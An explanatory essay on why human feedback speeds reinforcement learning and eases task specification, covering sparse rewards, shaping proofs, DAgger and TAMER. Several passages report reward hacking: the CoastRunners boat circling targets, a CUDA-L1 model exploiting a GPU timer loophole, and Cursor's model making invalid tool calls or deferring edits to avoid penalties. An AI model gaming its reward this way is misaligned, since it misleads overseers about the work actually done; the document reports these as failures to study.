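# Why learning from human interaction speeds up reinforcement learning and eases problem specification

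## What reinforcement learning asks of people, and three reasons to involve them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

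In principle, reinforcement learning requires little human work. An engineer writes a reward function (the rule that scores what the agent does, and so defines its task), connects the agent's inputs and outputs, picks a learning algorithm and leaves the agent to learn. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes this ideal and explains why it is often out of reach. Its example is a robot learning household chores. The robot's engineers move it between simulation, practice rooms and real houses, adjust its rewards as they go, and take over when it is about to break something or hurt someone.

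So people tend to end up in the process anyway. Researchers give three reasons to involve them deliberately: the agent learns faster, its task becomes easier to specify, and an agent that serves individual people has to adapt to what they want. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) names all three.

### The learning loop

A robot vacuum cleaner could use reinforcement learning to find its way back to its charging dock. Its state at each moment is its position in the flat and the direction it faces. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning left, which puts it in a new state. The reward function then returns a number, say 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over time.

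Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent tries to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. With γ at 0.9, a robot that heads straight for the dock is in a state with value 1 when it is one step away, 0.9 at two steps and about 0.39 at ten. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward itself, like the doorway of the room with the dock.

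At the start the agent knows none of these values. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and corrects that estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, "max" picks the best estimate among the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the robot rolls onto the dock, its estimate for that final move rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it reaches the spot just before the dock, its estimate for the move that brought it there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over repeated visits, the estimates also rise for moves farther from the dock. To find the dock in the first place, the robot needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is to take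 the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

### When success never comes

Until the robot first docks, every estimate in that formula and every reward is 0, so every correction is also 0. The robot can wander for a week and learn nothing. A reward that arrives only when the task is complete is called a sparse reward. The longer the task, the less likely the agent is to find the reward by chance. For simple cases, theorists can prove how long the search takes.

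Language models have the same problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. When the network had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded. They tried four training methods, three of which other researchers had designed for scarce rewards, and the success rate was still zero after each one. On a smaller network, with three branches of three nodes each, the model started with about 20% success and all four methods worked.

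Adding easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, ended the deadlock without any change to the learning algorithm. Nobody demonstrated or judged anything, which complicates the view that sparse rewards call for a human teacher. But the choice of easy puzzles mattered a great deal, because puzzles with only two branches taught the model to check two branches and stop, which was useless on the hard ones. Picking the right exercises is a kind of teaching, and it takes far less time than supervising the agent as it learns.

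Sparse reward remains a practical problem on larger tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs. The training method compares several attempts at the same bug, so when every attempt fails, the comparison gives no information about what to change. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward stayed flat.

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. This often speeds up learning, but *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that making rewards more frequent could lower the success rate. Extra rewards can also change what the agent learns to do.

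### When the reward is for the wrong thing

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal well enough.

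Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a failure of reward shaping, in which the points for targets were meant to help the agent but changed which policy was best. A known safeguard is to give every state a score φ(s) for how promising it is, and to add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the agent's reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for a term that depends only on where the agent started, so going in circles earns nothing extra. The CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap. The safeguard only protects a main reward that was right to begin with,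 and someone still has to come up with φ.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes the same failure in a measure that looks much harder to misread. A language model was being trained to write faster programs for graphics processors. Its reward was the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the new one. But the timer measured only work on the processor's main queue, and the model learned to write programs that put work on other queues. Of 250 programs, 82 exploited this loophole, and the apparent speedup was 18-fold. Prompt instructions did not fully fix the problem, so the researchers changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish. Users on GitHub, a site for sharing code, found another trick, in which the program delayed the computation until the timer had stopped.

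### What would count as evidence

The argument about speed is that human help improves sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can test this by training the same agent on the same task with and without help, but they also have to count the helper's time. Suppose an operator's corrections cut a robot's training from ten hours to two, and the operator has to watch the whole time. Using two hours of a person's time to save eight hours of robot time is worthwhile if the robot is expensive and easy to damage, but not in a simulator, where experience is easy to generate. In their own experiments, Abel and colleagues replaced the live teacher with a program that a person writes in advance, because a real human in the loop meant "a huge amount of work" and could make training unacceptably slow.

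Some recent robot studies report both the robot's performance and the amount of human help it used. *E2HiL* (2026) selects the most informative samples for the robot to learn from, and reports success rates 24.9% higher with 9.3% fewer human interventions than earlier methods. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot arm learning to pick up cubes asked for help based on its learning progress. It reached 100% success, against 61% without help, and used about half as many queries as an arm that asked constantly. The number of queries doesn't show how much of a person's time was used, though, because someone who has to stay on call for the next question can't do much else in between.

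Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without the person on call. They recorded one demonstration and had a program steer the robot back towards it whenever the robot strayed. On five of six tasks, the robot needed no more training time than one with a live operator. The method greatly reduced the human work, though people still labelled successes and failures by hand.

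The choice of comparison also matters, because beating an agent that gets no help is weak evidence for human teaching. A better method of exploration might have done the same. *POPE* (2026), for example, uses human-written solutions to guide a language model's attempts at problems it cannot yet solve. But when *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) compared giving a model the opening of a correct solution with giving it hints at varied strategies, the hints scored higher on average (0.438 against 0.415), even with the best length of opening picked separately for each benchmark.

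People can help specify a task because they can often recognise or show what they want when they cannot write it down as a formula. The reward can't be used to test this argument, since the boat succeeded by that measure. Good evidence would be behaviour that independent judges accept as the intended task, achieved with less effort than writing a reward by hand and repeatedly fixing it. OpenAI suggested that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the boat from circling, which is plausible, but the post doesn't report a test of it. Sometimes fixing the reward takes less effort than involving people, as it did with the clock in *CUDA-L1*.

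When the goal is a person's own, only that person has the information the agent lacks. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) gives the example of a prosthetic hand with several grips. The right grip for an object depends partly on the wearer, so a clinician normally sets the preferences and has to revisit them as the wearer gains experience. The hand could not discover these preferences by practicing on its own. To support this argument, a study should show that the same agent learns to behave differently for people who want different things, and that each of them is better off than with a fixed setting or a few questions at the start.

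There is little evidence of that kind, at least in robotics. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants outnumbered larger ones. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

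### The signals people can give

The literature is untidy about what to call the various kinds of human help. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, point out that "feedback" sometimes means a verdict on an action and sometimes a correction of it, which are quite different things to learn from. Five signals cover most of the ground:

| Signal | What the person does | What it conveys |
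|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Approves or disapproves of what the agent has just done | How good the behaviour was, but not what would have been better |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two behaviours | Which one the person prefers, but not by how much |
| Demonstration | Does the task while the system records it | One complete way to succeed |
| Intervention (correction) | Takes control while the agent acts | That the agent needed help at this point, and what to do instead |
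| Implicit feedback | Carries on as usual: clicks, rephrases a request, tenses a muscle | A clue to what the person wants, which designers have to interpret |

More informative signals tend to require more of the person. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task, and an intervention requires someone watching at the right moment, but an intervention is unusually specific. In the robot system of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the operator's action replaces the policy's, and the system stores the episode both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

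Approval is easier to give but harder to interpret. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a person always reacts a little late, and that the reaction may concern one moment or a whole stretch of behaviour. In a virtual-reality experiment on how closely a robot should pass people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback people volunteered captured how safe they felt better than feedback the system requested. Implicit feedback spares people most of the effort of responding deliberately. Alonso argues that deliberate signals such as mouse clicks demand the most mental effort, especially from someone who is busy with something else.

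### The person as teacher and the person as environment

People can also play two different roles in the learning loop. One is the teacher, who helps with a task that exists without them. The vacuum cleaner's dock is in the same corner whether or not anybody points the way. If the teacher leaves, the robot may learn more slowly or never reach the dock, but reaching it still counts as success.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the role with a small grid world that contains pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into one, the person blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent cannot tell whether the penalty came from the person or the lava. The lava remains dangerous, but the agent can learn to avoid it without falling in.

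In other systems, people's reactions define the task and also provide the feedback the system learns from. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. They consider the user the hardest part of the model's environment to simulate. In a trial against the previous version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

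Using people's reactions as a reward brings back the specification problem, because a reaction is only a proxy for what someone wants. Cursor's engineers at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers had to fix the reward both times.

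People also change in response to the agent. Coroiu and colleagues describe the two adapting to each other, so the agent is learning in an environment that keeps changing. One person can be both the agent's teacher and part of what it has to learn. For example, someone who gives a prosthetic hand a thumbs-up for the right grip is teaching it, and the hand has to learn how she likes to hold a cup.

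## Proofs that a teacher can shorten the search

The effect of a teacher is easiest to prove when the goal is fixed. *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) compares a Q-learning agent working alone with agents that have a critic or a role model. On some tasks, the time the lone agent needs grows exponentially with the size of its world, but with the right kind of help it grows only in proportion to the length of the solution.

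### A corridor with two ways to go wrong

A small example shows where the difference comes from. An agent starts at one end of a corridor and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the other end, n steps away. At each position, one of its three actions moves it a step forward and the other two move it a step back, or leave it in place if it is at the start. The agent doesn't know which action moves it forward, and the right one can differ from position to position.

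The agent can only choose at random, because all its estimates start at 0 and no reward arrives before the end. It takes 3 moves on average to get from the start to the next position. From there, two moves in three take it back to the start, and it then needs another 3 moves on average to return. In general, if the agent needs e moves on average to advance from one position, it needs 2e + 3 to advance from the next. The averages are therefore 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on. For a corridor of n steps they add up to 6(2ⁿ − 1) − 3n, which is 6,108 moves for ten steps.

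Now suppose a critic tells the agent after each move whether it was right, and the agent remembers the feedback. At each new position, the agent makes one wrong move on average before it finds the right one. A wrong move sets it back one step, and it needs one more move to return, which it already knows how to make. Each position therefore takes three moves on average, except the first, which takes two because a wrong move there doesn't set the agent back. The average total for n steps is 3n − 1 moves, or 29 moves for ten steps.

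| Steps in the corridor | Average moves, choosing at random | Average moves, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 171 | 14 |
| 10 | 6,108 | 29 |
| 20 | 6,291,390 | 59 |

### Whitehead's theorems

The corridor belongs to a class of tasks that Whitehead calls homogeneous. In these tasks, every action has a predictable result, and some other action undoes it. The goal is at most k steps away from any state. Every state less than k steps away has the same number of actions that lead nearer to the goal, the same number that lead farther away, and the same number that leave the distance unchanged. At distance k, the actions that would lead farther away leave the distance unchanged instead.

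Because of this regularity, the proof needs to track only the agent's distance from the goal, which goes up and down at random until the first success. Let P₊ be the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance. If P₊ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with k, with base P₊/(1 − P₊). In the corridor, P₊ is 2/3 and the base is 2, so each extra step roughly doubles the time. In a grid-like world, the number of states grows as a power of k, so the time is also exponential in a root of the number of states. Whitehead calls this "moderately exponential" in the size of the state space.

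Even a slight bias can make the search very long. With P₊ at 0.55, the base is only about 1.22, but its hundredth power is roughly 500 million. With P₊ at one half, the time grows only linearly with k. The practical importance of the result therefore depends on whether real tasks have the bias. An open floor mostly doesn't, because about as many moves lead nearer to the goal as farther from it. Whitehead's examples are assembly tasks, which do have it. A robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than helpful, because the parts have to go on in a certain order. Whitehead concedes that such tasks aren't homogeneous and treats his result as an approximation.

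His first remedy, Learning with an External Critic, is a form of evaluative feedback. The critic watches the agent and sometimes responds to its last action, with approval if the action was the best one and disapproval otherwise. The agent stores a running average of these responses for each state and action, separate from the task's reward. It then picks the action with the highest sum of this average and the estimate Q(s, a). Old responses lose influence unless the critic repeats them, so the agent can adapt if the task changes.

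With this help, the expected time is at most k × |S| × b / P moves, where |S| is the number of states, b is the number of actions in each state, and P is the probability that the critic responds to a given move. For the ten-step corridor and a critic who always responds, the limit is 10 × 11 × 3, or 330 moves. The true figure is 29, and Whitehead calls the bound weak. His abstract describes it as linear in the number of states, which leaves out the factor k. Still, the expected time no longer grows exponentially, even if the critic is mostly silent. A critic who responds to one move in ten raises the limit only tenfold.

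The number of states appears in the formula because the critic's feedback arrives late. By the time the agent learns that a move was wrong, it is in a different state and may not return for a long time. If the agent can undo wrong moves, the number of states drops out of the formula. Suppose a random action is right with probability p. The agent then needs 1/p attempts on average, and each failed attempt takes two moves, one to make and one to undo, so it needs at most 2/p − 1 moves for each step of the solution. In the corridor that is five moves per step, or 50 in all. The agent that took 29 moves did better mainly because it never repeated an action the critic had rejected. Whitehead proves a similar result for an agent that gives up after a fixed number of moves and starts again. He also expected critics to be most useful where neighbouring states call for the same action, since the agent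 can then apply late feedback in its current state.

In Learning By Watching, an agent learns from what it sees others do as if it had done it itself, without needing a critic. A hundred beginners who watch each other find the goal in roughly a hundredth of the time one would take alone, because the rest learn from the first to reach it. Their total number of moves stays about the same, though, and the time can still be exponential in k. If a skilled role model works on the same task in parallel, an agent that starts over when it has strayed for too long can learn the path in time proportional to the path's length.

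Learning by watching takes less effort from people than learning from criticism, because the role model doesn't have to pay attention to the learner. But the proof assumes that the agent correctly recognises the state, action and reward of whoever it watches, and Whitehead admits that his assumptions here are "overly simplistic". For a robot that watches a human hand through a camera, recognising the action may be most of the difficulty.

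None of these limits includes the teacher's time, and the ones for criticism assume that the critic is never wrong. In the ten-step corridor, someone has to watch all 29 moves. If that person gets 5% of verdicts wrong and the agent never revises what it has heard, the agent gets through the corridor without a false verdict in only about 36% of runs. If the critic wrongly approves a backward move, the agent will shuttle between two positions forever. The fading memory in Whitehead's algorithm can free the agent from such loops. He warns that a poor critic will bias the agent in the wrong direction, though he also reports simulations in which both methods worked despite noisy and missing feedback.

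### The same search without a teacher

Two years later, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that Whitehead's exponential search time came from the way he had set up the task. In his version, moving carries no penalty and every estimate starts at 0. An action that has just failed therefore has the same estimate as one the agent has never tried, so the agent has no reason to prefer the untried one.

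*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) explains that either of two small changes removes the problem. The designer can penalize the agent for every move or start its estimates high. Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts with every estimate at 1 instead of 0, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5. The first time an action earns no reward, its estimate falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 1), or 0.95. The untried actions are still at 1, so the robot tries those next. It may repeat itself for a while, but each unrewarded attempt lowers the estimate and pushes the robot towards places it hasn't explored.

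With a penalty of 1 per move, Q-learning reaches the goal in a number of moves that grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, also show that no method can improve on that growth rate in the worst case if it has to discover what every action does. Their example is a row of N positions. Each position has one action that leads a step forward and, for every earlier position, one action that leads directly back to it. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and needs (N³ − N)/6 moves, which is 220 for 11 positions.

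A critic wouldn't help this unlucky agent, because the agent has to make each wrong move before anyone can tell it that the move was wrong. But after watching a role model walk the row once, the agent could do it in 10 moves. The agent needs to know what to do instead, and approval and disapproval don't provide that information.

An agent with a better memory can also shorten its search without a teacher. The Q-learning agent keeps no map and chooses actions from the estimates at its current position. Koenig and Simmons describe a world of 101 states in which it can need 62,475 moves or more. In the same world, an agent that keeps a map and takes the shortest known route to its next untried action never needs more than 3,974 moves, but it does more computation between them.

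In the corridor, an agent that remembers where each action took it can tell when a move has led back to a familiar place. If it always returns to the farthest point it has reached and tries something new there, it needs 29 moves on average, the same as with a critic. The difference between 6,108 and 29 moves therefore reflects the inefficiency of random search more than the value of teaching.

The corridor is a special case, however, because every new place in it is closer to the goal. In a building where each room has two doors leading onward, ten levels deep, the goal might be in any of the 1,024 rooms at the end. A methodical agent without help has to look into about half of those rooms on average. An agent with a critic picks the right door first at about half the levels and otherwise makes two extra moves, one into the wrong room and one out, so it needs about 20 moves. Koenig and Simmons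 proved that search without a teacher takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number can be enormous. The critic keeps a real advantage in this building because the time with a critic depends on the length of the solution.

Their analysis assumes that each action always has the same result, the agent always knows which state it is in, the world doesn't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The last assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a robot driving down the stairs, which are a main reason people supervise robots. Kearns and Singh (1998), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, later proved polynomial limits for worlds where actions have random results, again without a teacher.

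Koenig and Simmons found that prior knowledge of the layout reduces the search further. A floor plan is a form of human help too, and a person has to supply it only once.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A person who can't supply a floor plan may still have a rough idea of which situations are promising. Potential-based shaping, the safeguard mentioned in connection with the boat race, turns such an idea into extra reward. With Φ(s) as the designer's score for state s, the bonus is

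F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policy is best, even if the scores are bad.

The reason is the cancellation already described. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

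The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, provided the run goes on forever or ends in a state with a score of 0. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the bonuses lower the total for every policy by the same amount. Likewise, from any state s, the bonuses lower the true value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

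The ideal Φ is the true value of each state. In the corridor with γ at 0.9, that is 1 for the position next to the goal, 0.9 and 0.81 for the two before it, and 0 for the goal itself, where the run ends. A forward move from 0.81 to 0.9 then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is 0. A backward move from 0.9 to 0.81 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171. Every right move earns a total of 0 and every wrong one brings an immediate penalty, as if Whitehead's critic were watching, though nobody has to. If the agent always takes an action with the highest estimate, it makes each wrong move at most once and reaches the end of the ten-step corridor in at most 48 moves.

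Anyone who knows the true values has already solved the task, so in practice Φ is a guess, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. A bad guess can't change what the agent should learn, but it can send the agent the wrong way for a long time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Giving an agent these bonuses has the same effect on its learning as starting its estimates at Φ(s) instead of 0. Such a hint is therefore a more informed version of the high starting values that Koenig and Simmons recommended.

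Other kinds of bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 for every forward step in the corridor and takes nothing away for steps back. An agent next to the goal can finish and collect 1.3, or it can step back and forward forever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. The best policy is now to never finish. Ng and colleagues proved that potential differences are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Human teachers tend to praise progress without withdrawing the praise when the learner slips back, so their praise can also make an agent go in circles.

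### When an imitator leaves the road

A demonstration avoids the search altogether. The simplest way to use one is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But when the policy acts, its own actions determine which states it meets next, so a mistake may lead it into a situation that the expert never got into and so never showed it how to handle.

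Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and the first mistake takes it off the road for good. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 37 off the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows more generally that if a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, its extra cost over T steps can be as much as εT². With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, this limit is 100, which guarantees nothing when each step costs at most 1, because the total cost can't exceed 100 anyway. The paper also cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula, which gives about 29 mistakes for these values. When errors persist like this and ε is small enough, a task ten times as long can have up to a hundred times as many errors.

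Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins like behaviour cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all the data collected, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that does best in a test. The expert can also make some of the decisions while the early policies are poor, so that they don't fill the data with situations a competent policy would never meet.

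The training data now include the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states it visits, the extra cost is at most uεT. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because the expert can quickly steer back. If u is 1, the limit on extra cost over 100 steps falls from 100 to 1. On a cliff path one mistake can incur the full cost on every remaining step, so u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

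The comparison slightly favors DAgger because its ε is measured on the states the learned policy visits, while the other ε is measured on the states the expert visits. A policy has to handle a wider range of situations to reach 1% error on its own states than on the expert's, and it may never do so. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, with the expert available for all of them.

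Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, and counted how often the kart fell off a track that floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger used one lap of labels per round, about 1,000 images, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. At five steering decisions per second, those 15 laps took about 50 minutes of driving.

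In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck, and travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 long. But the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it supplied 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which few people would do. The gain was much smaller on handwriting recognition, where misreading one letter has little effect on reading the next. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

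### Whether the expert has to stay

For more than a decade, the contrast between εT² and εT was the standard theoretical argument for keeping an expert involved. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that the gap is much smaller than it looked. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. Engineers already use this loss widely, including to train language models.

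Their main result concerns an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. With n demonstrations, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward possible in one run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

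The proof uses the policy's error per run, whereas the older analysis used its error per step. If a policy departs from the expert in only 1% of 100-step runs, it loses at most one step per run on average, even if it loses all 100 steps in each of those runs. An error rate of 1% per step, as in the older analysis, gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss controls the error per run, and that this error need not grow with the length of the task. That is plausible when the policy uses the same rule at every step, because a longer demonstration then contains more examples of the rule.

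But they also prove that for some tasks, no method can do better than a shortfall proportional to T/n, even if it can question the expert during training and mistakes are easy to repair. Interaction therefore has no general advantage over plain imitation. It can still help when a policy has a separate rule for every step, and in individual tasks with a favourable structure. If the expert sometimes acts at random, both approaches need more demonstrations, and interaction still has no general advantage.

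The assumption most likely to fail with people is that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The Super Tux Kart controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which probably can't reproduce a person's steering, and that may be why cloning stalled there. A human demonstrator may also see things the robot's camera doesn't capture, or act on a memory that the policy lacks. In experiments by Foster and colleagues on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance didn't fall on longer tasks, which matched their theory, but the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that interaction probably helps in practice and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

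Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that the answer depends on how one measures the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so under an interactive method the expert must label every state of a run, including the many where the policy was doing fine. Li and Zhang count individual labels instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, lets the policy act, picks one state at random from the run, has the expert label it with the action to take there, and updates the policy immediately.

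A label given on request probably costs more than one recorded during a demonstration, because the expert has to make sense of an unfamiliar situation. Li and Zhang call the ratio of the two costs C. Their guarantee is better than the one for behaviour cloning if C is well below R/μ, where μ is the most reward a single mistake can lose, much like u in DAgger. In a task with 100 steps worth up to 1 each, where a mistake loses at most 1, interaction has the better guarantee unless a requested label costs roughly 100 times as much as a recorded one. If a mistake can lose 20, the threshold falls to about 5 times.

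On four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each, STAGGER often needed considerably fewer labels than behaviour cloning. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. These experts were programs too, so the experiments can't measure C for a person. A person may need several seconds to label a single frozen moment of a robot's movement, when the same label would take a fraction of a second during a demonstration. A factor of that size could cancel the savings Li and Zhang measured.

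Li and Zhang also propose combining the two sources. The learner first discards every policy that contradicts the recorded demonstrations, then uses its questions to choose among the rest. This method's guarantee is never much worse than the guarantee for either source alone, and in some of their experiments it did better than both. Their model of the teacher's effort leaves out interventions, in which a person takes over and corrects many states in a row. They note that this may take less effort than asking about each state separately, and it is closer to how people correct real robots.

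## A Tetris player trained by approval and disapproval

A few demonstrations can save a robot hundreds of practice runs. Lin (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, trained a simulated robot to drive through doorways, dock with a battery charger and follow walls. In some experiments, Lin first steered the robot through the task a few times. The robot's Q-learning algorithm replayed these demonstrations repeatedly, along with the robot's own attempts, to estimate how much reward each move led to. Because it used these estimates rather than simply copying the moves, the demonstrations didn't have to be optimal.

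Without lessons, the robot needed 280 practice runs to reach a set standard at passing through doorways. With three lessons it needed 20, and with ten it needed 10. In one of seven experiments without lessons, it never learned the task. It also failed to learn docking in two of seven, because it learned early to avoid obstacles and so stayed away from the charger, which it had to bump into. Lessons helped less where the learner could find rewards by luck. In a survival game on a grid with food and enemies, they only cut the number of games an agent needed from 80 to 60.

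Lin suggested comparing these lessons with the approval and disapproval of Whitehead's critic.

### Learning to predict the trainer

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for agents that learn only from a person's approval and disapproval. They point out that someone who can't fly a helicopter may still be able to tell whether one is flying well. They first tried TAMER on Tetris, without using the game's score to train the agent. In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid 10 cells wide and 20 high. Complete rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The trainer watches the agent place each shape and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove.

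From these signals, the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer will respond to action a in state s. It describes each placement by how it changes 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The prediction is a weighted sum of these changes. After each signal h, the agent corrects every weight:

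weight ← weight + α × (h − prediction) × change in the feature

Suppose all weights start at 0 and α is 0.1. The agent places a shape that leaves a new hole, and the trainer disapproves, which counts as −1. The weight for holes falls to −0.1. From then on, the agent gives a lower score to any placement that adds a hole, including on boards it has never seen.

If the trainer doesn't press anything, the agent doesn't update its weights, because the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction and doesn't explore at random. When the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the prediction for that action eventually falls below that of another, and the agent tries the other action instead.

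In Tetris, the trainer has more than a second to respond to each placement. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added a way to handle faster tasks and used it for Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for a person to judge each action separately. The agent therefore treats each signal as equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and divides the credit among its actions accordingly. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

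Unlike Q-learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers a placement's later consequences when approving or disapproving of it, so the agent only has to choose the action it expects the trainer to like best.

### A fast start and a low ceiling

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of whom knew artificial intelligence well and four of whom had no background in computer science. Each practised on two agents before training the one that counted. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for agents that learned from the game's score:

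| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The head start is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Knox and Stone mention that policy iteration began with hand-set weights that could already clear about 30 lines. Another version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because it soon got worse.

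Training took little human time. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the experiment itself. But a computer can easily play many practice games, and the genetic algorithm ended up clearing almost 9,000 times as many lines as the human-trained agent. Knox and Stone developed TAMER with tasks in mind where practice is more expensive, such as driving.

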